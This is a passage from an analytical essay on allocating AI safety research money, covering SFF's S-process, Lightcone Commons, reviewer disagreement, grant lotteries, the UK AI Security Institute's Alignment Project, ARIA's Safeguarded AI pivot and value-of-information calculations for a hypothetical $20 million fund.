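The simulation can also help donors who took no part in the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimated where another $5 million or $15 million would have gone. The evaluator METR would have received $220,000 of the $5 million or $1.21 million of the $15 million. A small donor could use such a list to find organisations that several informed people wanted to fund but couldn't.

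#### Conflicts of interest

Many of the people who know AI safety organisations well enough to judge them also work for one. In the 2021 round, the recommenders declared their conflicts of interest and voted on them. Anyone with a conflict could not fund the organisation and could join the discussion about it only to answer questions.

Recusal hurts an applicant less here than it would on a panel that needs a majority, because another keen recommender can still provide the money. In 2025, for example, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sat on the main track. The institute got $1.6 million, with only $46,000 from that track and nearly all the rest from the freedom track. But recusal doesn't remove informal conflicts of interest. The field is small, and a recommender with 200 applications to consider will find it easier to trust people they know.

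#### Too many applications

SFF recommenders in 2026 were supposed to spend 30 hours considering more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes on each. If all 12 recommenders planned for the main round had kept to 30 hours, each hour of their time would have directed about $177,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been a recommender four times, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he spent longer but still felt short of time. He thinks the process is worth keeping but describes it as under great strain.

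Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in July 2026, tries to fix this by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their field. It plans a round every three months, and evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets (Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026).

Suppose a funder with $3 million in the round wants a project to have up to $100,000, and one with $1 million wants it to have $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, $75,000 and $25,000, and the second funder adds the last $50,000, so each pays $75,000. This weakens the reason to wait for others to pay, but a funder who hides their interest can still leave the other to pay the full amount. Mowshowitz admits that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks it would be obvious if they did.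 That is more plausible for a dozen people who know one another than for a platform with hundreds of newly rich donors.

Habryka has also criticised SFF's application form as confusing, and its managers for stopping speculation grants to advocacy groups in the 2026 round. Habryka guesses that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million in funding. Habryka now runs a rival platform and leads an organisation that SFF has funded, and so is an insider with more than one stake in the matter. Still, the criticisms show that the people who run such a system can shape its results, even when the rules leave every choice to the judges.

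### Budgets for worldviews, regrantors and directors

Coefficient Giving divides its money among worldviews, which are sets of values and beliefs that favour different kinds of giving. For example, one person may care mostly about people alive today, another also about farm animals, and a third mostly about the long-term future. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, argued for this approach in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). The foundation considered each view plausible and did not expect evidence to settle which was right. If it had funded only the view with the highest estimated value, one debatable assumption, such as how much chickens matter morally, could have determined the whole budget.

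In a 2018 update, Karnofsky expected to recommend at least half of the available money for work aimed at the long-term future, and about a tenth for straightforward charity, such as proven health programmes. Fixed shares can be wasteful when one worldview offers a superb opportunity and another offers only ordinary ones. Karnofsky therefore proposed giving up a modest amount of ordinary good by one worldview's standards when this would do an exceptional amount of good by another's.

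This approach is better suited to disagreements about values, which no evidence can settle, than to disagreements about facts, such as whether proofs apply to real neural networks.

Regranting gives individuals smaller sums and more freedom. A regrantor can fund a researcher within a week, without drawing curves or waiting for a committee. SFF's speculation grants and Lightcone Commons' "direct grants" work similarly. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it more than that, the first $10,000 of the award refills the grantor's budget. Direct grantors therefore soon run out of money unless they pick projects that others later want to fund. This is a sensible check on quality, but it also rewards guessing what the evaluators will like, and one purpose of regranting is to find work the evaluators would miss.

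A funder can also put one programme director in charge of all the money for a topic. The American defence research agency DARPA has long worked this way, and Britain's ARIA has adopted a similar model. A director can assemble projects that depend on one another and stop those that aren't working. If C in the example fund needs $8 million to hire a useful team, even Q's whole share would leave it $1.33 million short, so splitting control three ways might produce a team too small to succeed. A director with $8 million could fund C in full, but would lose most of that money if their theory were wrong.

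### How much reviewers agree

If judges' ratings are mostly noise, giving each judge their own budget means the grants will mostly reflect that noise. The best-known test of whether ratings are this noisy is *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 43 experienced reviewers in four panels evaluating 25 real cancer research applications.

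On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different applications. The reviewers also didn't agree in their written comments, or in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. An application's score seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed.

An earlier paper from the same experiment found that discussion brought the members of each panel closer together but left the panels further apart. Agreement within one panel therefore does not show that another panel would agree with it. This is another reason for the example fund to collect ratings before its advisers meet.

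The study probably makes reviewers look worse than they are. The NIH eventually funded all 25 applications, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision, so the reviewers were comparing only good proposals. Elena Erosheva and colleagues showed in *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (2021) that looking only at the best applications can make reviewers seem not to agree at all, even if they agree fairly well across the full range. Reviewers may be able to tell the best third of applications from the worst third, but not 12th place from 15th.

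The fund's advisers are also judging broad problems rather than individual proposals, and they have given reasons for their ratings. Q gave C 60 points because of a belief about whether proofs apply to real networks, so Q would probably give a similar number next month. The fund could check by asking the advisers to rate the problems again. If the ratings change a lot, using the mean is safer than giving each adviser a separate budget, because random errors partly cancel out. The case for separate budgets is stronger when the differences are stable and based on conflicting assumptions.

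### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can't rank the applications in the middle of a list, a funder can choose among them by lottery. In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak applications, sometimes fund the outstanding ones outright, and leave the rest to chance. This avoids arguments over tiny differences and stops reviewers from favouring their friends in the draw. It may also help unusual proposals that no committee would put first.

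New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants for these grants. Of the 126 who responded, 63% approved of the lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it, but only 40% supported lotteries for other types of grant. Winners were more supportive than losers. Most applicants said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, even though saving applicants' time is one of the main arguments for lotteries.

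The British Academy began a trial lottery for its small grants in 2022 and reported more applications, from a more diverse group of researchers. The trial had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of this the lottery caused. Neither example shows whether lotteries lead to better research. To find out, a funder would have to divide similar applications at random between a lottery and ordinary review, then compare the resulting work years later.

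The example fund could instead pick one adviser by lottery and let that adviser spend all $20 million. Nobody would have a reason to exaggerate or hide plans, because the others would spend nothing. But if returns are logarithmic, this would on average be as bad as wasting $3.9 million, judged by the pooled ratings. A lottery makes more sense for choosing among five similar evaluation teams than for choosing between A and C.

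### Kitcher's argument for a divided community

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a research community can do better when its members pursue different approaches, even if they all agree on which is most promising.

A research community can improve its chance of solving a problem by having someone work on a method that everyone considers worse. Suppose ten teams have a 60% chance of solving a problem if they all use the favoured method, and nine teams would have a 59% chance. If the tenth team switches to a rival method, with a 10% chance of success, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works rises to 63% (1 − 0.41 × 0.90).

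But a scientist who only wants to use the best method will not switch. Kitcher pointed out that less noble motives can help. If one of the ten teams will get all the credit for a solution, each has only a 6% chance of getting it. A team that moves to the rival method has up to a 10% chance, so an ambitious team has a reason to make the switch the community needs. Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), arguing that giving the credit to whoever makes a discovery first helps spread scientists sensibly across research programmes.

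Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg replied in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011) that these models assume too much knowledge. Each scientist has to know what the others are working on and how an extra person would change each method's chances of success. When scientists can see only part of the community, or disagree about those chances, they may divide themselves badly among the methods. In AI safety, funders often don't know what other funders are planning, let alone how an extra $1 million would change the prospects of interpretability.

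A related argument is that researchers can agree too quickly. Kevin Zollman's simulations in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) suggested that a community whose members share results too freely can settle on the wrong theory, because a few unlucky early findings persuade everyone to abandon the right one. Members who are stubborn, or who hear less from the others, keep the right theory under study. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues, later found that this effect appears only under fairly narrow conditions, mainly when the problem is hard and the community is small. AI safety research may well meet both conditions, but nobody has measured them well enough to know.

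Kitcher's argument supports varied research rather than varied judges, since one well-informed planner could also send the tenth team to the rival method. Separate judges help when a single committee would keep funding the favourite, perhaps because it decides grants one at a time and the favourite looks best each time. Variety also has to be measured across the whole field. C already has Resolution and its $160 million, so Q's money might add less variety than a grant for something that none of the three advisers ranks first.

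### The cost of divided control

Three judges may each spend a day investigating the same evaluations team and ask its director the same questions. The team may then have to write three reports about one project. Judges can avoid most of this duplication by sharing notes and splitting bills, though they lose some independence if they read one another's notes too early. A small fund should probably have one person gather the facts and let each judge interpret them separately.

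Splitting control among several judges makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. If a single committee wastes $5 million, the board knows whom to ask, but when a formula combines the choices of 12 recommenders, each can say that others also funded the same project. Three of SFF's 12 recommenders in 2025 chose to stay anonymous, and SFF published the amounts by track rather than by person. Anonymity protects recommenders from lobbying and lets them turn down friends, but outsiders can't check anyone's record. A funder could keep the names private while recording who directed each dollar and what they expected it to achieve.

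The most serious objection to separate budgets is that one enthusiastic judge can fund a project that every other judge considers useless or harmful. Suppose a project would do harm, and each of six judges has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one judge makes the mistake is 47%. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, and it gets worse as the number of judges grows.

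For most research, a mistaken grant only wastes money. If Q is wrong about C, the grant will have paid mathematicians to prove theorems that weren't needed. But publishing a new method for bypassing a model's safeguards could help attackers, so a second opinion matters much more there than variety. Lightcone Commons gives nobody a veto, and in 2021 SFF's recommenders unanimously gave up a power to keep grants they opposed off the public list. A funder could reasonably do without such powers for ordinary research and still require a majority for grants that could do serious harm.

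The example fund can get many of the benefits of divided control with little of this risk. It could spend $17 million according to the pooled ratings and give each adviser $1 million to spend alone, but ban them from funding their own projects. If P and R followed their own ratings and Q put the whole million into C, C would get $5.4 million, not far above the $5.0 million in the pooled budget.

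## What differs for governments and public research bodies

If the example fund belonged to a ministry instead of a foundation, the ratings from advisers P, Q and R would mean the same thing and the arithmetic would not change. But the ministry would have to justify its choices to rejected applicants and auditors, fit its spending into annual budgets, and answer to voters who may worry about different harms.

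### Reasons and equal treatment

A foundation can fund a team because one programme officer trusts its leader. Public bodies generally have to judge all applicants by the same published criteria and be able to explain a rejection. In September 2026, applicants to a British call for cybersecurity research thought a funder had failed to do this. CRANE, an academic network, was distributing money from UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder. It used an AI tool to reject half the proposals before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would reassess all the applications.

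An AI tool may choose between proposals no worse than human reviewers, who often disagree about the same proposal. But rejected applicants want a person who can explain the decision and answer for it. A funder with too few reviewers could state in its call for proposals how it will use AI, and leave the rejections to people.

Treating applicants equally also takes time. Coefficient Giving approved its first funding for Jacob Tsimerman's institute in 12 days. The British government's Alignment Project opened for applications on 30 July 2025 and announced its first grants on 20 February 2026, almost seven months later.

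### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, runs the Alignment Project. The fund started with just over £15 million and had £27 million by the time of the first awards, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other partners include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

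The fund was large for the field in 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, which also funds Transformer, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. But Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than four times as large as the fund.

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s research agenda covers how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. *Our priority research areas* divides these goals into questions for different disciplines, so that an economist or a mathematician can go straight to the relevant part. It does not rank the areas, and AISI warns readers not to judge an area's importance by the length of its entry, which mostly reflects where its staff and collaborators have worked. *The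 Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that AISI deliberately favoured areas it thinks AI safety researchers underrate, so the agenda partly reflects one institution's judgement about which areas are neglected.

Applicants to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project first submitted an outline of up to 1,200 words. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether anyone could act on the results, and the team's ability to deliver. An application had to pass all five, so a brilliant idea with no route to practical use would be rejected. If R applied this rule to problem C (mathematical guarantees), C would probably fail, because R doubts that AI companies would adopt the results.

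More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7% of applications. Each shortlisted team worked with an AISI researcher, called a research sponsor, to improve its proposal. The sponsors had no say in the final decision, so that they could not favour projects they had helped to shape.

This safeguard covers only the second stage. About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came in the first, when research sponsors reviewed the outlines. The original timetable left one week between the deadline and the results to review what could have been nearly a million words. Unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). AISI did treat applicants' questions equally, by answering them in a public document instead of by private email.

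AISI describes three of the funded projects in some detail:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or deliberately forget.
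- The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to steer models away from misaligned solutions.

Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Bengio's posts at the Université de Montréal and the research institute Mila, but not the connection to LawZero. This isn't evidence of favouritism, since advisory boards often have no part in choosing grants and AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage. But the announcement could have spared outsiders from wondering by saying what part, if any, Bengio played in the decision.

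### Annual budgets and changes of government

AISI recommended that projects it paid for directly last four to six months, while projects across the whole coalition could last six to 24. According to the guidance, decisions were due in November 2025, four months before the British financial year ended in March, which may explain the short projects. One applicant pointed out at a webinar that starting two weeks after the decision left no time to recruit anyone.

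The Alignment Project also usually pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones. A university can cover salaries in the meantime, but a new nonprofit may not be able to.

Annual budgets can favour problems that produce value early, regardless of merit. Suppose a public version of the example fund can promise only the first year's money, and there is a 25% chance that the next budget cancels the rest. If evaluations (problem A) produce half their value each year, their expected value falls by 12.5%. If problem C produces nothing until its second year, its expected value falls by 25%. A government can avoid this by committing the full sum at the start, where its rules allow, or by leaving longer projects to partners that are freer to commit money over several years.

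Future rounds are uncertain too. The AI Security Institute (AISI) told unsuccessful applicants they could revise and resubmit their proposals, and in February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

Britain also changed prime minister in 2026, from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham. The new government announced another £120 million for AISI in October. But both leaders belong to the Labour Party, so this is a weak test of whether research priorities survive a change of government.

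### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public body, runs the Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million, more than twice as much as the Alignment Project. The programme began with the thesis of one programme director, David "davidad" Dalrymple.

Dalrymple's original plan, published in early 2024, resembled problem C. It proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and mathematical proofs to limit the risks from other AI agents. ARIA wanted guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One part of the programme would build the mathematical tools, a second would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results to real systems.

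In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the next phase of the second part, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that AI companies now seemed likely to produce many of the abilities the programme needed without ARIA's help. A dedicated team would have added so little that ARIA would probably have selected nobody.

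When Dalrymple mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible but quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved it on a call. The decision freed £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, for the mathematical tools.

ARIA later dropped a planned call for applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became director.

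In the updated thesis of May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to help AI agents produce software and other systems, along with proofs that those systems work correctly. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists closed projects alongside active ones.

The case shows how quickly one director can move money. ARIA also published reasons specific enough for outsiders to test, such as the prediction that companies would develop the missing abilities themselves. But much of the burden fell on applicants who had nearly finished their proposals. ARIA could have reduced it by warning in the call that it might cancel, or by paying teams for some of their preparation.

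Both the plan and the change also depended heavily on one person's view of AI progress. The interview describes several colleagues agreeing with Dalrymple and nobody arguing against him. ARIA could have asked a critic to write a page opposing the cancellation and published it with the decision, with hardly any delay.

Much of ARIA's £59 million now supports proofs about what AI systems produce, and less of it supports guarantees about how the systems themselves behave. This change matters as much as the original budget to a funder working out who already pays for C.

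### Companies that employ the experts

Officials need advice from AI companies, particularly on protecting model weights (problem D). But these companies also lobby governments and might prefer public money to go to research they can use rather than research that could justify new rules for them.

The Alignment Project gives companies a more direct role, because each funder may score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI could therefore influence which proposals its £5.6 million supports. Grantees may not spend their grants on lobbying, but the rules don't restrict lobbying by the companies that fund the project. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that the companies' support came amid questions about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

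Governments and public research bodies would lose too much knowledge if they excluded company experts. They would do better to ask those experts factual questions, such as how much it would cost to protect a model from a hostile state, and have people with no stake in the answer set the budget. At least one adviser from outside the companies should check the answers, since a company that dislikes a security rule has a reason to overstate the cost of complying.

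### Harms that voters rank differently

Specialists' lists of research problems can leave out what voters care about. In the IAPS survey, O'Brien and colleagues deliberately omitted governance and the social effects of AI, so experts could not rate research on job losses as a separate entry.

The British government's October 2026 package responded to public concern about jobs, but with little money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £10 million a year to study how AI will change work, presenting this partly as a response to workers' fears of being replaced. The same package included £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for AISI and £130 million for two cyber defence projects. Security clearly got much more, though the comparison is rough because these sums may cover several years.

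That split could still be right, because studying the labour market may cost far less than building a biosecurity laboratory, and voters may underestimate dangers that have never happened. But how much a lost job matters compared with a small chance of a pandemic is a question of values. Elected officials can therefore set the shares for broad groups of harms and let specialists divide each share among research problems.

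If a ministry reserved $2 million of the example fund for research on jobs, A would receive $6.0 million of the remaining $18 million, B (interpretability) $3.3 million, C $4.5 million and D $4.2 million. Voters would have changed the fund's purpose without having to judge any technical proposal.

### Instruments besides grants

Governments can do things that most foundations cannot, such as buying AI systems in bulk or requiring companies to report incidents. Which instrument will help depends on why there has been little progress on a problem.

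| What is missing | Suitable instrument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Grants, or prizes if the goal is easy to check | An evaluations team has a plan but cannot pay salaries |
| People | Training places and fellowships | Too few researchers can supervise interpretability projects |
| Access | Computing power, model credits, agreements with companies | Evaluators see a model only after its release |
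| Awareness | Official priorities, shared incident reports | Security researchers do not know that weight theft needs their skills |
| A buyer | Procurement | AI companies have no reason to adopt a safer method |

O'Brien and colleagues recommend training programmes, subsidised access to leading models and official statements about neglected research. An ordinary grant may not substitute for these measures. The Alignment Project, for example, excludes training costs because it expects teams to have the necessary skills already.

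Some rules also limit who can receive money. Companies that received more than £315,000 in certain public subsidies over three years could be ineligible for Alignment Project grants, although some partners accept applications from for-profit companies. A limit like this could seriously hinder D if the best applicants are security firms.

Even when money is the problem, a grant helps only if the work would not have happened anyway. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project and asks applicants to propose research that needs its money to go ahead, according to the institute's *Grants*. Applicants have a reason to say that their research does, so officials should check with other funders.

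With a prize, the funder pays only for success, but entrants cover their own costs until they win. A prize would suit D better than C. A ministry could offer $1 million for a system that keeps hired attackers from copying a model's weights for 30 days, whereas a prize for "a useful guarantee" would lead to arguments about whether anyone had won.

Access to computing power, models and expertise can be worth more than money. The Alignment Project offers computing power from Amazon Web Services and advice from AISI's researchers. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits fit poorly with the Treasury's aim, stated in the same announcement, of reducing dependence on other countries. They probably cost the companies less than their face value, and a laboratory that relies on them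 may find it harder to criticise the suppliers.

Naming priorities costs a government little and may influence how others spend their research money, as well as how the government spends its own. The AI Security Institute published its research agenda partly to encourage other organisations to work on the same risks and fund them. Naming a problem is unlikely to help if everyone already knows about it and there are too few researchers to work on it.

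Sharing information can reveal problems that a survey of experts would miss. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AISI was testing the latest models in October 2026 after working with their developers and the US government, and ministers were considering how organisations should report near misses. Near-miss reports could show officials which failures nearly happen in practice, and so which research is most urgent.

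Procurement can create demand for safety research. Two British pilot projects using leading AI models have helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. A government that buys such models could require suppliers to protect the model weights or use a proven safety method.

A purchasing rule might change R's view of C. If it raised R's estimate of the chance that companies adopt the research in time from 5% to 40%, R's estimate of the chance that the research makes AI safer would rise from 1.1% to 8.6%. Doubling the mathematicians' grant would not address R's doubt that companies will adopt the research in time.

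### How the United States and Britain chose priorities

The United States consulted the public before setting its priorities. In early 2025, the White House invited comments on a national AI Action Plan, and more than 10,000 people and organisations replied. The plan, published that July, recommended that the defence research agency DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. It also recommended making these subjects priorities in the next national strategic plan for AI research. In a separate consultation in April, officials had asked how to rewrite the previous administration's version of the strategic plan, particularly to support research that companies would neglect because it offered no quick profit.

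In Britain, staff and directors at AISI and ARIA set much of the research agenda, while the Treasury decided the largest sums. This was faster and drew on more technical knowledge, but gave outsiders less influence over priorities.

The American plan did not explain how officials weighed the comments or which of its priorities experts had disputed. Anyone looking for dissent would have to read through thousands of published submissions. AISI's agenda presents the institute's own view, without ratings from people who disagreed. A national plan could easily acknowledge disagreement about priorities, as the Singapore Consensus does, and add a page on the two or three largest disputes.

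### What an official should publish

Outsiders can judge a decision only if they can see what the official knew and how that led to the budget. If the example fund were public, its record might look like this (the interests are invented):

| Item | What the fund would publish |
|---|---|
| Problem list | The four problems, who proposed them, and what the list leaves out |
| Ratings and spread | Mean and range for each problem: A 33 (20–50), B 18 (12–28), C 25 (5–60), D 23 (8–37) |
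| Reasons | C gets $5.0 million, although two of the three advisers rank it last, because the board trusts all three equally and Q considers C far more valuable than the rest |
| Interests | Q's university may apply for money under C; R owns shares in an AI company |
| Date of review | A fixed date halfway through the two years, with the evidence that would change the budget |

The board should explain the most awkward part of its decision. A rejected applicant would learn nothing from a statement that the fund chose "a balanced portfolio of high-impact research". The board should also explain any departure from the advisers' ratings, such as money reserved for research on jobs, so that nobody mistakes a political choice for a technical one.

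Advisers may be more candid if their names stay off their ratings. With 50 advisers, an official can publish anonymous ratings and a separate list of names and interests. With only three, readers could tell from the interests who gave which rating, so it is better to tell the advisers from the start that their ratings will be public.

Some details should stay secret. A report on D that described how attackers had reached a model's weights would help future attackers. The fund could still publish the sum, the reasons and whether the attackers succeeded, and let an auditor with security clearance read the rest.

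## Paying for tests that could settle a disagreement

The example fund could spend part of its $20 million on finding out which of its advisers is right, then divide the rest accordingly. The value of information is the most the fund should pay to learn something before committing its budget. It depends on how much the answer would improve the way the fund divides its money, so a result that fascinates researchers may be worth nothing to the fund.

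### What certainty would be worth

Suppose returns are constant and the fund could learn for certain whether P, Q or R is right. Without knowing, its best choice is to give everything to A (evaluations), which achieves 33.3 points on average. With that knowledge, it would give everything to A if P is right (50 points), to C (mathematical guarantees) if Q is right (60 points), or to D (weight security) if R is right (37 points). Each adviser has a one-third chance of being right, so the average is 49 points. The fund would then need only $20 million × 33.3/49 = $13.6 million to achieve the 33.3 points it expects now, so it should pay up to $6.4 million for certainty.

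With logarithmic returns, certainty is worth less because the fund already spreads its money. Its budget wastes $1.9 million if P is right, $5.0 million if Q is right and $3.2 million if R is right, so certainty is worth up to the average of these, $3.4 million. (Strictly, the fund should take the geometric mean of the sums not wasted, but that also gives $3.4 million.)

*Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* (Flight, Brennan and Chick, 2025) sets out the terms health economists use for these quantities. The expected value of perfect information is the value of certainty, and no real test can be worth more. A real test only reduces uncertainty, and its value is called the expected value of sample information. Subtracting the cost of the test from that value gives its expected net benefit.

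All these figures depend on the fund being honest about its uncertainty. *A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research* (2019) warns that people who underestimate their uncertainty may wrongly conclude that they need no more research. If the fund were 90% sure of P and gave Q and R 5% each, certainty would, with constant returns, be worth only $0.9 million instead of $6.4 million.

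### A one-year test of problem C

The fund could pay a team to spend a year trying one method for C. The method passes if it makes a small language model measurably safer than ordinary training does, and if an AI company agrees to try it on one of its own models. Q gives the method a 70% chance of passing. P gives it 20%, mainly because P doubts it will work on a real network. R gives it 10%, mainly because R doubts a company will want it.

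After the test, the fund should use Bayes' rule to update its credences. It multiplies its credence in each adviser by the probability that adviser gave to the result, then scales the three products so that they add up to 100%. The advisers gave the method an 80%, 30% and 90% chance of failing. The fund's credences started out equal, so if the method fails, the new ones are 80/200, 30/200 and 90/200, or 40%, 15% and 45%.

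| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before the test | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Adviser's forecast of success | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Credence after a success | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Credence after a failure | 40% | 15% | 45% |

The credences after a success match the forecasts only because the fund started with equal credences and the forecasts happen to add up to 100%.

The fund then averages the advisers' ratings again, using the new credences as weights. With logarithmic returns, this gives the following budgets:

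| $ million | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a test | 6.67 | 3.67 | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| After a success | 5.40 | 2.84 | 8.90 | 2.86 |
| After a failure | 7.30 | 4.08 | 3.05 | 5.57 |

C's share rises from 25% to 44.5% after a success and falls to about 15% after a failure. Keeping the original budget would waste about $1.8 million after a success and $0.6 million after a failure. The fund expects a success one time in three, so the test is worth about $1.0 million. With constant returns, it would be worth $3.0 million, because the fund would move the entire $20 million from A to C after a success.

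A test is therefore worth buying at $400,000 but not at $2 million, unless returns are close to constant. If some of the cost pays for research on C that the fund would have supported anyway, only the extra cost counts.

Updating by Bayes' rule also discourages exaggerated predictions. If Q claimed a 95% chance of success, a success would raise the fund's credence in Q to 76% instead of 70%, but a failure would cut it to 3% instead of 15%.

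### Which tests to buy

A test is worth paying for only if the advisers' predictions differ, at least one result would change the budget, and the result arrives before the fund commits the money. If all three advisers had given the method a 40% chance of success, neither result would have changed how much the fund trusted any of them, even if the test taught them a lot about alignment.

A test is worth little when the forecasts differ only slightly. Suppose P, Q and R give another method chances of 30%, 40% and 25%. With constant returns, A would remain the best choice after either result, so the test would be worth nothing. With logarithmic returns, it would be worth less than $60,000.

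Flight and colleagues describe clinical trials that can stop recruiting early if the results so far suggest that recruiting more patients would be poor value. This works only if doctors learn the first patients' outcomes while still recruiting others. Similarly, a two-year test can't help a fund that must commit all its money within one year, though it may help the next fund.

If several tests meet these conditions, the fund can compare each test's value with its cost. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) suggests a similar method for agencies choosing which studies to follow up. They would estimate the value of more data on each study, give extra weight to results that matter to more people, and divide by the cost of the research.

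Good tests are hard to think of. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned their answers into 75 questions about possible future events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their views. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

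Even so, the best question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, provided only about 6% of the information that certainty about extinction would. The fund's test of C is worth 29% of the value of certainty, but that figure uses invented numbers and a different measure. A fund should find it easier to design a useful test because it only has to choose between research problems. Eight forecasters are too few to show much about which questions are best, and the Institute found the process laborious. It recommends writing only one or two questions per interview.

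### Holding back only the money that depends on the result

The fund does not have to wait a year before spending anything. Whatever happens in the test, it will want to spend at least $5.40 million on A, $2.84 million on B (interpretability), $3.05 million on C and $2.86 million on D. It can commit these sums, about $14.1 million, immediately. The remaining $5.85 million goes to C after a success, or to A, B and D after a failure. (The cost of the test would reduce all these amounts slightly.)

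For C, this amounts to a staged grant, in which a team gets some of the money at the start and the rest only if it meets a condition.

Waiting loses value if a dollar does more good now than it will in a year, as Coefficient believes. If the delay makes each dollar 5% less useful, holding back all $20 million loses the equivalent of $1.0 million, which is as much as the test is worth. Holding back $5.85 million loses $0.3 million. Before counting the test's price, holding back this smaller amount to wait for the result would be worthwhile unless the delay made those dollars at least 17% less useful.

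In AI, a year's delay could easily cost that much, and the question may be out of date before the answer arrives. This happened with the part of the Safeguarded AI programme that ARIA cancelled in 2025, but the first phase had been small. ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for a single £18 million grant, which other teams could also compete for (ARIA, 2025). Because the money came in stages, ARIA could still redirect the £18 million when the plan stopped making sense.

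However, the first phase only involved collecting proposals from teams, so it could not have revealed the problem, which was progress at AI companies. A staged grant needs a condition about outside developments as well as one about the team's work. For C, the fund could check at the end of the year whether anyone else has already built what the team was trying to build.

A fund can also choose projects where people can find out sooner whether something works. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, gave this as one reason for turning from physical systems to software and computer security.

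### Trying new options or backing the best one

A fund that repeatedly makes grants faces a version of what mathematicians call a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler has several machines with unknown payout rates, and each play earns money and gives information about that machine. A gambler who always plays the machine that looks best may never discover a better one, but too much experimenting wastes money on bad machines.

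Suppose an established evaluations team does 10 units of good per $1 million. A new team has a 30% chance of doing 20 units and a 70% chance of doing only 4, an average of 8.8. If the fund had only one grant to make, it should choose the established team. But suppose a $1 million trial grant would show how good the new team is. On average, the trial would do 1.2 fewer units of good than giving the same money to the established team, but there is a 30% chance that every later $1 million would do 10 more units. The trial is worthwhile if the fund will have more than $400,000 left to spend on the better team afterwards. With $5 million left, the expected net gain is 13.8 units.

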